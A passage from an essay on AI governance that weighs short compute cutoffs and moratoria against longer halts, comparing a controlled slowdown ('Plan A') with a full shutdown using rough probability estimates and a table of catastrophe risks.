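Short delays can also help by giving governments time to agree on longer ones. Suppose the six-month cutoff raises the chance of a 20-year halt by five percentage points. With a 30-year response, such a halt gives about a 50% chance of success, compared with about 5% after the cutoff alone. The extra chance of a halt then adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of success, more than the 1.6 points from the six months of research.

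By the same arithmetic, a cutoff would do more harm than good if it used up political will and so made the 20-year halt less likely by more than about three percentage points. Someone who believes the response takes decades should therefore care more about a cutoff's political effect than about the months it adds.

Nobody has measured whether a cutoff makes a later halt more or less likely. It could make one less likely by giving false assurance. But officials who impose a cutoff have to find out where the chips are, settle who may give the order, and learn how developers evade it, and they would need the same knowledge for a halt.

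In MIRI's own plans, small steps can lead to large ones. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding more demanding steps as political will grows. They note that arms control agreements have historically developed this way. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, because tracking them will get harder. They find that most plans for a halt depend partly on technology that is far from ready, such as chips that can reliably report their own location, so starting late could make a halt impossible even if governments wanted one.

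The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, puts forward two measures that don't come close to a near-certain stop. It supports research bans while admitting that they "wouldn't stop everyone". Some researchers would carry on illegally, but they would have less money and fewer competent colleagues, so algorithms would improve more slowly. The supplement warns against letting "the perfect be the enemy of the good". It also suggests paying AI researchers to do harmless work, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

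The claim in the MIRI works is that a delay is not enough, not that it is worthless. Yudkowsky called the six-month moratorium "better than no moratorium" and an improvement on the margin in the article explaining why he would not sign the letter. Scher and colleagues defend a long halt because a shorter one might fail, but leave world leaders to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of different lengths. According to the supplement, slower progress is valuable even when some research continues.

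*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* sounds more absolute, because it considers the risk unacceptable in every scenario except a halt. But it still rates some of the unacceptable risks lower than others. It rates the danger of losing control as medium if countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and high if companies carry on much as they do now. It also lists slower AI development among the advantages of the sabotage scenario.

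### Shutdown or controlled slowdown

People who agree that the world needs years, not months, disagree about how to use them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would slow AI development through a verified deal between the major powers. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, saying that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. In the plan's scenario, AI matches top human experts about five years after the deal and becomes superintelligent about five years after that. The main alternative is Plan S, for shutdown, in which governments halt the development of more capable AI until there is very strong agreement that it is safe to resume.

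According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown but doesn't recommend one, on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard to win support for. One Plan A author has estimated a risk of roughly 35 to 40%, with wide error bars, that an international deal will dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. If that risk stayed the same in each five-year period, the deal would have only a 13 to 18% chance of lasting 20 years.

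The head-start formula gives researchers about a one-in-four chance of finishing before such a deal fails if the response takes 30 years on average, and about a two-in-three chance if the response takes five. These figures are rough because the risk of failure might fall as governments get used to the deal, or rise as chips spread. But if they are close to right, a halt meant to last decades may itself be a delay of only a few years.

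Supporters of a controlled slowdown therefore want to get as much safety research as possible out of each year. More capable AI can help with the research, and researchers can learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Supporters argue that if a deal collapsed after three years, the world would have made much more progress under Plan A than under a complete halt. They also worry that a ban on AI research would slow alignment research.

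Supporters of a shutdown reply that AI able to do the hardest parts of alignment research will probably be too dangerous to use. They also think Plan A asks too much of regulators, who would have to judge repeatedly whether the next model was safe while companies pressed for permission. A ban on new training is a simpler rule, and governments would find it easier to agree on and harder to weaken gradually.

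A collapse might also be more dangerous under Plan A, because countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown. Under the plan, each side would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the other's data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat is not credible. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Attacking would immediately do enormous harm to China's own citizens. It might not even help China win, because the United States could first copy its models and algorithms elsewhere.

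A shutdown has a similar weakness if governments leave existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might then break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on inspections and enforcement to make it safe enough.

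Much of this disagreement is about how much the chance of successful alignment depends on the years of lead that careful developers can spend going slower at the critical stage. The value of a delay depends on how much extra time would raise that chance, given the lead the developers already have. Supporters of Plan A expect large gains between no lead and several years of lead. Someone who thinks that current methods can't work at all would expect the chance to stay near zero even with many years of lead, and would see little point in a short delay.

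Each row of the table above gives points on a simple version of this curve. Even with a 30-year response, each of the first few years of delay adds about three percentage points. A short delay is worthless by itself only if the curve is flat at the start, and I don't see how anyone could know that it is. One of Plan A's supporters has described an attempt to survey experts about the curve, which would at least show how widely they disagree.

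Soares holds one of the most pessimistic views and still sees some value in Plan A's controlled slowdown, mainly as a possible step towards a lasting stop. He doubts that the plan would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But in comments that thezvi quotes, he says the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, which he thinks could work. He concludes that trying Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal".

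The two plans also begin in much the same way, since both require governments to locate large collections of chips and monitor their use. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that Plan A would still do some good if governments carried it out only partly or badly. Officials can therefore start tracking chips and decide who may order a compute cutoff before they settle the dispute.

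### The half-successful moratorium

Some critics of a moratorium think a half-successful one would be the worst outcome, because careful developers would obey it and lose their lead while careless ones kept working and finished first. The careful developers would then have no advanced AI of their own to build defences with. Similar objections apply to a pause that ends too early or is easy to evade.

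*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, led to an exchange about this danger. One participant thought a pause would never get enough international backing, so governments would either pause with too small a coalition or give up. Another, who supported international limits, agreed that AI might advance unusually fast if governments paused and then removed every limit. Lifting the limits in stages would reduce that risk, whether they came from a pause or a compute cutoff.

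The claim about the worst outcome depends on alignment being feasible, an assumption its defenders state openly. If the careful developer would probably fail at alignment too, the world loses little when that developer stops. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in a hypothetical case with two developers, where whoever finishes first determines the outcome. Without restrictions, each is equally likely to finish first.

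| Policy | Alignment is feasible: careful developer 10%, reckless 50% | Alignment is very hard: careful developer 95%, reckless 99% |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 30% | 97% |
| Moratorium that only the careful developer obeys | 50% | 99% |
| Cutoff that lets the careful developer finish first | 10% | 95% |
| Halt that binds both | 0% while it lasts | 0% while it lasts |

A half-successful moratorium does serious harm if alignment is feasible but makes little difference if it isn't, so people who share MIRI's pessimism about alignment have less reason to fear one. They can also reply that even a modest chance that alignment is infeasible justifies trying for a full halt, because extinction would be far worse than a successful moratorium. Critics answer that trying for a full halt may produce only a partial one, which could also lead to extinction if alignment was feasible after all.

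A compute cutoff aimed at the reckless developer avoids this problem, because it holds back the developer more likely to cause a catastrophe. It only has to last long enough for a careful one to finish first. But if the authorities cut off whichever developer is easiest to reach, they could get the opposite result. A careful company that rents its chips from American providers and obeys orders may lose many months, while a reckless one with its own machines loses none.
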